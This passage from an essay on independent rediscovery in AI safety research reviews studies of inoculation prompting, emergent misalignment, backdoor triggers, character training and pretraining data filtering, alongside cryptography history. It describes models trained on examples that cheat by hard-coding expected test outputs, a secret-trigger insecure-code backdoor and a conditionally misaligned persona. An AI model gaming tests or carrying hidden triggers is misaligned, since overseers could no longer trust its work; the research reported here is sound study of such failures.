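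Inoculation prompting is for developers who must fine-tune a model (train it further on examples) with data that teaches both something useful and something harmful. Suppose the examples are answers to programming problems, and every answer cheats by hard-coding the output that the test expects. A model trained on them learns both to program and to cheat. To reduce the cheating, the developer adds a sentence to each training prompt, requesting code that passes the given test and fails on everything else. After training, the developer removes the sentence, and the model cheats less than it would have if the sentence had never been added. Both groups offer much the same explanation, which is that a model that already cheats when asked can fit the examples without becoming much more inclined to cheat in general.

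Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In their simplest experiment, they trained it to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced this effect across three datasets, and the model still learned the narrow task.

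In the other paper, which has the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) focused on whether a model still learns what the developer wants. They used smaller open models and four kinds of unwanted behaviour: cheating on programming tests, judging restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambience, agreeing with a user's wrong answer in arithmetic, and writing abusive replies on Reddit. The technique reduced all four without much loss of the wanted skill. In the programming experiment, two of the four inoculation prompts produced models that solved more problems than the untrained model, although every training example showed cheating.

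The agreement is substantial evidence because the groups used mostly different models, data and measures. A quirk of GPT-4.1 can't explain why the technique also worked on Llama or Gemma. Wichers and colleagues also found that a small change in wording could weaken the technique. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against sycophancy, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much worse. Tan and colleagues reported a similar sensitivity, with prompts that mentioned malice working better than prompts that mentioned only evil. Because both groups found this sensitivity, it is less likely to be a result of either group's choice of prompts.

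But the findings were not fully independent. Both groups knew of an earlier experiment, co-written by Daniel Tan, in which training on insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment if the user had asked for the code for teaching purposes. Both papers also cite a third concurrent paper, by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, which applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. That paper is not a fully independent confirmation either, because Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Nevan Wichers also co-wrote the paper by Wichers and colleagues.

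#### The disagreement about mixed data

Real training data usually contains both good and bad examples, and the two groups got different results on such data. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code whose prompts contained a secret trigger and 6,000 pieces of secure code whose prompts did not. Telling the model that it was evil did little to stop the trigger from working later. Telling it that it was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token worked well. In the discussion under the joint announcement, a member of the group predicted that inoculation would be much less effective on even slightly mixed data unless the prompt accurately described all of it.

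A member of the other group replied that he had found something different. Wichers and colleagues had trained a model on equal numbers of cheating and honest solutions, with the request to cheat placed before every one. The resulting model programmed better than the untrained one with every inoculation prompt they tried. He also suggested follow-up experiments.

The results may not contradict each other. In Tan's data, the trigger marked exactly when the model should misbehave, whereas nothing in Wichers's prompts separated the honest solutions from the cheating ones. Still, either group's work alone would have given developers the wrong general advice. Readers of Tan would have thought they had to sort the data first, and readers of Wichers might have put the same sentence in front of all of it.

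Almost a year later, members of both groups, including Tan, Gillioz and Maxime Riché, worked together on *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested six combinations of wanted and unwanted behaviour. It found that putting the inoculation prompt in front of some clean examples by mistake had little effect on how well it suppressed the unwanted behaviour, which fits Wichers's result. But models kept more of the wanted behaviour, and on average misbehaved less, when the developer set aside a small set of clean examples and trained on them with ordinary prompts instead of inoculating every example. Labelling a bad example as clean did much more harm than labelling a clean example as bad.

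The exchange depended on both results being public. The disagreement emerged in the discussion of the joint announcement because researchers from each group could read the other's paper. If one group had worked at a company that did not publish, outsiders would have had only one result and no reason to doubt it.

#### What both groups underestimated

The most serious criticism of inoculation prompting came later and applies to both papers. If every training prompt contains the same sentence, a model may come to associate everything it learns with that sentence, including the behaviour the developer wants. When the developer removes the sentence, good and bad behaviour then both fade. This is called conditionalization. Part of the apparent success in suppressing bad behaviour may just reflect the difference between training and test prompts. Dymkiewicz and colleagues credit Riché and Niels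 Warncke, who both co-wrote Tan's paper, with showing in 2026 that wanted behaviour can become too dependent on the training context.

The loss can be large. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with inoculation prompting on a sports task. Leakage is how much unwanted behaviour appears without being asked for, on a scale from 0 to 1, and retention is the share of the wanted behaviour that survives.

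| Model | Leakage without inoculation | Leakage with inoculation | Retention without inoculation | Retention with inoculation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.887 | 0.285 | 89.7% | 19.3% |
| Gemma | 0.769 | 0.194 | 94.5% | 14.3% |
| OLMo | 0.425 | 0.424 | 49.5% | 25.8% |

On Qwen and Gemma, the unwanted behaviour fell by about 70% or more, but most of the wanted behaviour disappeared too. On OLMo, the technique had no benefit and still did some harm. These results come from one task in a paper proposing a rival technique, so they are probably not typical. Even so, they are very different from the impression the two October papers gave together.

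Both groups looked for side effects. Tan and colleagues found that inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it use fewer capitals, though this didn't happen with Qwen. Both groups tried irrelevant sentences, which worked much less well than real inoculation prompts, so conditionalization can't account for the whole effect. But both trained with an extra sentence and tested without it, because that is how the technique works. A flaw in that comparison would affect both sets of results, so their agreement would not rule it out.

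In further tests, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a related problem, which they reported in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless ones. The 90 questions all used a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model later gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in that format. Inoculation reduced this to almost zero in most training runs, but the figure rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back. Some of the models also called themselves Hitler when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Tan was also an author of this paper. Much of the testing that exposed the technique's weaknesses therefore came after publication, from people who had helped to discover it, and had little to do with two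 groups having found it separately.

These results matter because a large company uses the technique. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in the company's production reinforcement learning. Neither of the October papers by Tan and Wichers had tested reinforcement learning, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the technique works there. To judge whether their own findings applied to Anthropic's training, Dubiński and colleagues had to assume some of its details, such as that the model learned from its own attempts. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own answers to approximate this, the inoculation prompt still triggered misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. *Inoculation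 Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a direct test in reinforcement learning, in which inoculation prompting failed in at least one training run.

Anthropic therefore disclosed the result, but not everything an outsider would need to repeat it. Partial disclosure like this may be more common than complete secrecy. If an outsider approximates the missing parts and gets a different result, she can't tell whether the company's result or her approximation is wrong.

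### The graphite measurements

During the Second World War, physicists in the United States withheld a correct measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, and a misleading German measurement went uncorrected. To build a nuclear reactor with natural uranium, physicists needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Graphite was the obvious cheap candidate. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be usable, provided it was very pure. Szilard had been urging physicists to keep such results from Germany, and the group did not publish its finding.

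In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe tested graphite that he believed was very pure and concluded in early 1941 that it absorbed too many neutrons. The usual explanation is contamination, probably by traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Szilard knew about boron and had pressed American manufacturers for cleaner graphite. If the Columbia figure had been public, Bothe would have had a strong reason to suspect his sample. The German project instead relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one Norwegian plant that the Allies sabotaged.

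This case belongs in the third row of the table of hidden and public results, with a hidden positive and a visible negative. The Americans wanted the Germans to be mistaken, so for them the secrecy worked. A company that withholds a safety result usually doesn't want other developers to be mistaken, but it may leave them in the same position, with a failed test of a method that works and nothing to compare it with.

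Historians disagree about how much Bothe's measurement mattered. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle reported in 1941 that impurities could explain the high absorption. The historian Mark Walker argues that German army officials knew graphite might work if it were pure enough, but preferred heavy water because purification looked too expensive. The German project was also tiny compared with the American one and might well have failed even with perfect graphite. If Walker is right, Hanle corrected the error within months, without any help from Columbia, and the army still preferred heavy water.

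The case also carries over imperfectly to AI safety. Pure carbon absorbs the same proportion of neutrons in New York and Heidelberg, so one of two conflicting results must be wrong. But a training method may work on one model and fail on another, in which case both results can be right. A disagreement between a hidden result and a public one may therefore help show where the method works, which is useful but a different kind of correction from finding an error.

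### Different starting points, common sources

People sometimes infer independence from researchers' different starting points. The alignment researcher John Wentworth said on the podcast AXRP that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come "from extremely different directions" and were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. He called this convergent evolution. If three people with such different starting points identify the same bottleneck, that is some reason to think the bottleneck is real.

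But Wentworth also said that people's views tend to converge the longer they are in the field, because they work through the problem until they see what is really difficult. They also read one another's work and talk to one another during those years, which would produce convergence whether or not the shared view was correct. The contributor who complained that MIRI had not explained its failures was more critical, describing the newer research groups' approaches as "correlated with each other". Either way, agreement that a question is important is not evidence for any particular answer to it.

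A 2026 case from cryptography raised the problem in a new form. On 23 July, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted a proof about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop an eavesdropper from splitting one encrypted message into two readable copies. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a proof of the same result three hours and eighteen minutes later. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, neither team knew of the other. Both had heard about the problem at the same talk that month, and both credited the same AI model with the central idea. The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

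The researchers were independent in the ordinary sense, and they worked differently. Ananth and Sahai used a system built at UCLA that helps models propose and criticise solutions, while Ragavan directed the model himself in two-hour stretches. But if the model tends to miss a certain kind of error, both proofs could contain it. Scientific American observed that the episode raises questions about what counts as independent discovery. As a test of the result, the second proof is weaker than one from an unrelated source, but it still adds some evidence because each team refined or redirected the model's work.

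Because other experts can check a proof line by line, a second proof matters less as a test of the first. Two experts, Anne Broadbent and Andrea Coladangelo, have said that the results appear convincing, although neither paper had passed peer review when UCSB described them. Much of AI safety research can't be checked just by reading it. When a researcher reports that a method makes models more honest, reading the paper cannot establish that the method will do the same for the next model. Independent experiments therefore matter more in such research, and a shared source of error does more damage.

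*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recovered keys from a small version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that is a candidate for an American standard. A separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. Because the two attacks used different models and different mathematics, they are much less likely to share a mistake than two attacks that used the same model and method.

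This limits how much cheap automated research can reassure safety researchers. Suppose a company uses its own model to find a safety method and keeps the method secret, and an outsider later asks the public version of that model the same question. Her rediscovery may cost little, but it is likely to repeat any mistakes the model made the first time. If she wants her result to count as a check, she should use another developer's model, or at least evaluate the method in a different way.

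### Why not publish and then replicate?

A critic can accept all this and still call rediscovery a poor way to test results. In the earlier example, discovering a result took twelve researcher-months and deliberately replicating it took four. If the first group publishes, somebody can check the result with a third of the work, and everyone can see both findings. The replicators can also choose the test most likely to expose a mistake, whereas a rediscoverer tests the first result only by accident and may use the same data or model because they are popular.

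Defenders of rediscovery reply that deliberate replications are rare, even though in theory they need few resources. Matthew Makel, Jonathan Plucker and Boyd Hegarty estimated in 2012 that only about 1% of papers in leading psychology journals since 1900 were replications. Researchers get more credit for a new result than for confirming an old one, and rediscoverers think their work is new, so they have the usual incentive to do it. But the case of inoculation prompting suggests that safety researchers do retest published methods when the method is popular and the experiments need few resources, at least because anyone who proposes an improvement has to compare it with the original. The defenders' argument is stronger for results that take many resources to reproduce, and for negative results, which few people want to improve on.

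Defenders also point out that replicators know what they are supposed to find. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the example of Robert Millikan, whose measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low. Later physicists' figures rose only gradually to the right value, because they looked harder for errors when a result was far from Millikan's than when it was close. A withheld result can't bias a rediscoverer in this way, because the rediscoverer has no published answer to compare with.

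This bias reduces the advantage of replication, but only a severe bias would remove it. Suppose that half the time, knowing the original result leads replicators to reproduce it whether or not it is true. One positive replication then takes four months and raises the probability that the result is true from 0.80 to 0.86. Three take twelve months, the same as one rediscovery, and raise it to 0.93 if all are positive and the bias affects each independently. The rediscovery, if fully independent, raises it to 0.94. If the bias affects only a quarter of replications, two positive ones are enough to beat the rediscovery, and they take eight months. So the critic is right that a funder should prefer replication, provided that the first group publishes and somebody pays for the replications, but an outsider who doesn't know the result exists can arrange neither.

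A company could also address the bias more directly by paying an outside team to investigate the same question without seeing the company's answer, then comparing the two results. The team would need more than four months because it would have to work out its own approach, but it would know that the question was worth asking. This would keep the two findings independent without leaving the comparison to chance. The company could do it confidentially with a result it was not yet willing to publish.

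## The view that separate discoverers find different things

Two groups that make the same discovery seldom learn exactly the same thing. One may want it for a purpose that never occurred to the other, or notice a consequence that the other missed. A rediscovery therefore often includes something the first group did not know. Some people defend rediscovery by arguing that this new knowledge can be worth more than the part that was repeated.

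Cryptography has two well-documented cases in which a withheld result was independently rediscovered and the first holder eventually disclosed the original, so outsiders can compare the two versions. Both cases are famous, and known cases are a selected sample, so they are better evidence of where the new parts of a rediscovery come from than of how common new parts are.

### Public-key cryptography

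For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement. The receiver makes two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anybody can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key will decrypt it.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and Ralph Merkle had been working on a similar one. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with a practical system, RSA. In December 1997 the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, disclosed that three of its employees had made these discoveries first.

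The first was James Ellis. Schneier (1998) reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that Ellis got the idea from a wartime proposal by a researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The receiver of a call would add noise to the line and then subtract it to recover the speech, while an eavesdropper would hear only noise. The sender needed no secret because the receiver both added and removed the noise. In 1970 Ellis proved that a digital version could exist, but his scheme relied on large tables and was thoroughly impractical.

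Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver multiplies two prime numbers and publishes the product, N. To send a number, the sender raises it to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder. With the small primes 3 and 5, N is 15. The message 2 becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8. The receiver, who knows the two primes, can work out that raising 8 to the seventh power recovers the message, because 8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves a remainder of 2. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who knows only N has no known practical way to find the decryption exponent on an ordinary computer. RSA uses the same arithmetic but lets the designer choose the encryption exponent, and a small one makes encryption much faster.

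| Idea | At GCHQ | In public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A practical system based on multiplying primes | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| Agreeing on a secret key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| Digital signatures | No known record | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

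The last row is the most important new part. A digital signature proves who wrote a message. The writer transforms the message with their private key, and anybody can check the result with the public one. Cocks's arithmetic already allowed this. In the toy example, the key owner can sign the message 2 by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder, which is 8. Anybody can then check the signature by raising 8 to the fifteenth power, which leaves a remainder of 2. GCHQ had the mathematics for signatures three years before Diffie and Hellman published the idea, but apparently didn't notice.

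Schneier attributes this to what each side wanted. An army distributes keys down its chain of command, and soldiers don't need to exchange secrets with strangers, who are either civilians or the enemy. Businesses and private individuals deal with strangers all the time. In his view, GCHQ never saw its discovery as a solution to the key distribution problem and did not think of signatures. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* likewise credits Diffie with introducing digital signatures, although it acknowledges GCHQ's earlier work on encryption.

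This is an argument from absence, since GCHQ chose which papers to release. But an agency claiming priority for the rest of public-key cryptography had good reason to claim signatures too. There is also some positive evidence in an internal paper of December 1977, where Ellis wrote that people were considering applications but that many worried spoofing might make the method unusable. An enemy could substitute his own public key for the receiver's and read everything. In the standard public solution, a trusted party digitally signs a statement that a certain key belongs to a certain person. Loren Kohnfelder, an undergraduate at MIT, proposed this in his 1978 thesis, and websites still identify themselves in much the same way.

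GCHQ first released its papers as retyped copies, so outsiders had to take its word that it had made the discoveries first. The security researcher Ross Anderson suggested that somebody might have altered them. GCHQ later published scans of originals, and the retyped versions turned out to differ only in formatting and small errors. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reported the release of Ellis's scans. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie has accepted the claim of parallel invention.

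Secrecy delayed public access to the basic idea by six years and to a practical system by four. Online commerce was still two decades away, so the delay probably did ordinary users little harm. GCHQ doesn't seem to have gained much in the meantime. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that the agency hesitated to use the method because it wasn't sure it was secure. Outside mathematicians could have helped assess that. According to Schneier, the first military device to use public-key cryptography came in the 1980s, long after the academic work.

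### Differential cryptanalysis

The second pair is closer to pure repetition. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher to protect traffic between cash machines and banks' computers. The United States adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. It encrypts 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes half the message with part of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. IBM published the tables but didn't explain how it had chosen them, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

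Around 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's designers had known the attack, which they called the "T attack", since at least 1974 and had chosen DES's S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency, they kept it secret because it worked on many ciphers and publishing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries.

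The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. Each round combines both messages with the same key bits using exclusive or, so the key cancels when the attacker compares the two. The attacker therefore knows how the inputs to an S-box differ without knowing the key.

In an ideal S-box, the input difference would then reveal nothing about the output difference. Each input difference has 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so each output difference would occur twice. Real S-boxes are less even. For one input difference in the first S-box of DES, half of the output differences never occur and one occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. The attacker follows the most probable differences from round to round. When a pair of messages produces the predicted difference, the attacker can start to deduce bits of the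 key.

The best pattern against DES repeats every two rounds and holds through each repetition with a probability of 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir found ways to avoid needing it in the first and last rounds, so it has to hold for only twelve rounds, or six repetitions. That happens about once in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, tries, roughly the number of chosen messages their attack needs. Trying every key takes up to 7.2 × 10¹⁶ encryptions, but the attacker can do those on their own computer. Getting a bank's machine to encrypt 160 trillion chosen messages is much harder, and Coppersmith considered the attack infeasible.

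Coppersmith helped design DES and defended it in print as an IBM employee, so he was not a neutral witness. But the cipher's design supports his account. IBM's rules allowed no output difference to occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, and forced most patterns to spread across several S-boxes. Biham and Shamir found that even small changes to DES could make it much weaker against their attack, which would be very unlikely if the designers hadn't known about the attack.

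Biham and Shamir therefore rediscovered the attack itself. It is harder to tell what else they found was new, because IBM's early notes are not public. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) applies the attack to a long list of other systems, including FEAL, Khafre, LOKI and Lucifer, an earlier IBM cipher. IBM had not done this in public. IBM also had a set of design rules for resisting the attack, which Biham and Shamir lacked, although outsiders had worked out several of the rules from the published tables.

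The clearest new finding came from Mitsuru Matsui, a researcher at Mitsubishi Electric, who was inspired by Biham and Shamir's work to develop linear cryptanalysis, which he published in 1993. It needs less text than the differential attack, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the messages. The following year he used it to break DES in fifty days on twelve workstations. Coppersmith recalled that IBM's design rules had only partly guarded against this attack, and wrote that a stronger rule would have made DES more resistant. Knowing the differential attack had not led IBM's designers to protect DES fully against the closely related linear attack, which Matsui discovered within about three years of reading the public version.

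The sixteen-year delay did identifiable harm. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, a faster alternative to DES. A year later Bert den Boer broke its four-round version by comparing encryptions of related messages, an early form of the same idea. If IBM had published its rules along with DES, NTT's designers could have tested FEAL against them. The secrecy also fed the suspicion that DES had a trapdoor, although IBM was hiding a strength. But the American government wanted foreign ciphers to stay weak, so from its point of view the delay was a benefit.

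### Rebuilding character training

AI safety has no comparison as clear as these, because companies have disclosed far less about their safety methods than GCHQ and IBM eventually did about their ciphers. But outsiders have fully rebuilt some methods that companies described only in outline. One is character training, which developers use to give a model lasting traits such as curiosity and honesty, rather than only teaching it to avoid harmful answers.

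Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the method in a few sentences. Researchers write a list of traits. Given the list, Claude generates messages that relate to the traits, writes several replies to each, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic then trains a second model on these rankings and uses that model to train Claude. The company published some of the traits, but no code, training data or measurements of how well the method worked.

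In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) say that companies had not disclosed the full details of character training, and present what they believe is the first open implementation. They trained three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt eleven personas, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions in character, and they trained the small models to prefer those answers to their own.

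So far this mostly repeats Anthropic's approach, with a separate teacher model in place of self-ranking. Maiya and colleagues then added a stage that isn't in Anthropic's description. The partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it further on this text.

To test the extra stage, they gave a model a conversation that began with an ordinary answer from its untrained version, then asked it to "tell me more". A classifier tried to recognise the persona in the second answer. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the model returned to character more reliably.

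| Model | Without the extra stage | With the extra stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Maiya and colleagues also devised a new way to measure character. Models describe themselves unreliably, so the researchers told a model to answer while adopting one of two traits, without saying which, and had a second model guess the trait from the answer. From 25,000 answers, they could rank about 150 traits by how strongly the model preferred them. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving persona, it was 0.87, so the three models had acquired similar characters. The only evaluation Anthropic's account mentions is by researchers, who closely check how each trait changes Claude's behaviour.

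The results have weaknesses. All the trained models were small, and another AI model did much of the judging, which Maiya and colleagues acknowledge could introduce bias and circularity. They also report that only the malicious persona noticeably reduced general ability, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to below 48% with both benevolent personas they tested.

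This is only loosely a rediscovery. The researchers had read Anthropic's outline, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, works at the company. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the extra stage was new to the company or only to the public. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it aligns Claude partly by training it on synthetic documents that fit its constitution, the company's statement of Claude's intended values. That somewhat resembles training a model on its own biographies. But Maiya and colleagues drew on published research about synthetic documents, so the resemblance may come from a common source.

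The clearest gain is that outsiders can now experiment with character training. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification*, for instance, uses it to investigate why Claude 3 Opus so often explains its own good intentions. Even with one open implementation, though, public research remains limited. Lambert (2026), a co-author of *Open Character Training*, described the area in lecture slides as "largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid 2026".

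### Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data

A model that has never read about biological weapons should be less help to someone who wants to build one. Developers can try to achieve this by removing dangerous documents from its training data. In 2025 several companies mentioned doing so, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of them gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, how they had removed it, or how they had judged the result.

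O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, built an open version. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list typical of hazardous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored about half of them. The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filter.

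The same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) published their own filtering experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They called the other study concurrent. The two studies are therefore a case of concurrent discovery, although companies had already mentioned earlier filtering without explaining it.

| | Anthropic's experiment | The open study |
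| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject removed | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biology related to weapons |
| Model size | "Medium", with no figure | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Effect on hazardous knowledge | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% | Close to guessing on the harder of two tests |
| Effect on other abilities | No significant loss | No loss observed |
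| Retraining on hazardous text | Not tested | Up to 10,000 steps |
| Code and models released | No | Yes |

O'Brien noted in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that both teams, using different methods, reached the same broad conclusion that a filter can remove hazardous knowledge without much harm to the rest. He found this conclusion harder to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI, and called for more fully open research. Without the details of a company's filter, outsiders can't tell whether filtering itself failed or the company just had a poor filter.

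The most valuable new part of the open study was its test of tampering. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of hazardous biology text. Their scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could go further, although O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be hard to get. They also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and that no defence they tried withstood both retraining and such prompts together.

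O'Brien and colleagues also reported a failure. Anthropic had published a small, successful demonstration of changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, and they tried to use the idea to teach their models false biology. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that even false text familiarised the models with the subject and helped them guess.

In Anthropic's study, Chen and colleagues found a different problem. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier on artificial test documents but was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to recheck what a smaller classifier had flagged. With this two-step filter, the model did slightly better on hazardous questions than with no filter, so a company that had measured only the classifier's accuracy would have chosen the wrong filter.

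Companies may have a good reason to withhold some of these details, since a list of what they remove could help someone find dangerous material. The open team largely avoided this problem by filtering knowledge that only resembles the dangerous kind. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* explains that this let the team be relatively open about its data and results. The team still didn't release the documents it had removed.

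### Would publication have brought the new part sooner?

Each of the four rediscoveries added something new, but that doesn't show that secrecy helped to produce it. If GCHQ had published Ellis's paper in 1970, somebody might have read it and thought of signatures by 1972. In that case, secrecy delayed both the rediscovered result and the new one.

People who think ignorance helps can point out that readers tend to adopt an author's way of seeing a problem. Ellis called his idea "non-secret encryption", which draws attention to encryption and away from signatures. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson were able mathematicians who could build on one another's work, yet as far as anyone knows, none of them thought of signatures in the six years before Diffie and Hellman published. If published, Ellis's impractical tables might have persuaded outsiders that the idea led nowhere. Publication can also reduce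 the incentive to try. Maiya and colleagues could write a paper about the first open implementation because none existed, and a team with a limited budget might not have trained several language models from scratch if a company had already published a thorough study of filtering.

But the GCHQ mathematicians shared an employer and a purpose as well as a way of seeing the problem, and the purpose seems the better explanation. Diffie and Hellman were thinking about how strangers could do business over computer networks. If they had read Cocks's paper, they would still have had that problem, along with a working solution to half of it. That solution needed only a reversal of the two keys to produce a signature. The filtering studies fit the same pattern. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to protect open models, which anybody can retrain, so they tested retraining. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's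 weights, so it had less reason to. In both cases, a group that knew about the other's work could still have produced the new part.

Several people have also read a result and quickly added to it. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman developed RSA after reading Diffie and Hellman, and announced it the following year. Matsui took about three years to get from differential to linear cryptanalysis. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* appeared in January 2026, five months after *Deep Ignorance*, and cites it as encouraging evidence. It removes individual tokens, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, and it reports that the effect of filtering grows with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out medical content slowed learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

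A rough calculation shows that publication can be more likely than not to produce the new part sooner, even if readers have only a small chance of adding it each year. Suppose that under secrecy an outsider rediscovers the result after six years and adds the new part at the same time, as happened with signatures. If the holder publishes at once and the chance that some reader adds the new part is *q* each year, the chance that it arrives within six years is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁶. This exceeds one half once *q* is above about 0.11. For a delay of sixteen years, as with differential cryptanalysis, *q* needs to be only about 0.04. The calculation leaves out the benefit of having the repeated part earlier, which favours publication further. It also assumes that the rediscoverers would contribute nothing extra if they had read the original, although they are among its most likely readers.

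Examples of quick successors are well known because they succeeded, so they probably overstate *q*. Some ideas may also be so different from a published approach that nobody who has learned the approach will think of them. Even then, a field doesn't need to keep every result hidden if a few people choose to work on the problem before reading the literature.

Character training comes closest to a direct test, because Maiya and colleagues had read a partial description of the original. That description evidently didn't confine them to Anthropic's approach, since they added a new training stage and a new way to measure character. A full description might have constrained them more, but it would also have spared them much of the work of rebuilding what Anthropic already had.

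## Whether less communication keeps research diverse

When one group publishes a promising result early, other groups may drop their own approaches and follow it. If the result is misleading, or if a better approach is still untried, the whole field may settle on the wrong approach. Some people argue that some separation is good for research because groups that can't see each other's results will try more approaches, which makes it more likely that somebody finds the best one. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI, from simulations of scientific communities and experiments in which people solve problems in groups.

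### Zollman's model

The best-known simulation is in the philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), which begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment. They already know how well the old treatment works, so using it teaches them nothing about which is better. Their initial estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each researcher uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

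Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both trials come out slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 2/3. If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tries it again, and they never learn that it is. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

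The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process many times. Researchers start with random estimates. In each round they use the method they think is better, see their own and their neighbours' results, and update their estimates by Bayes' rule. The simulation ends when everybody uses the old method or everybody is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

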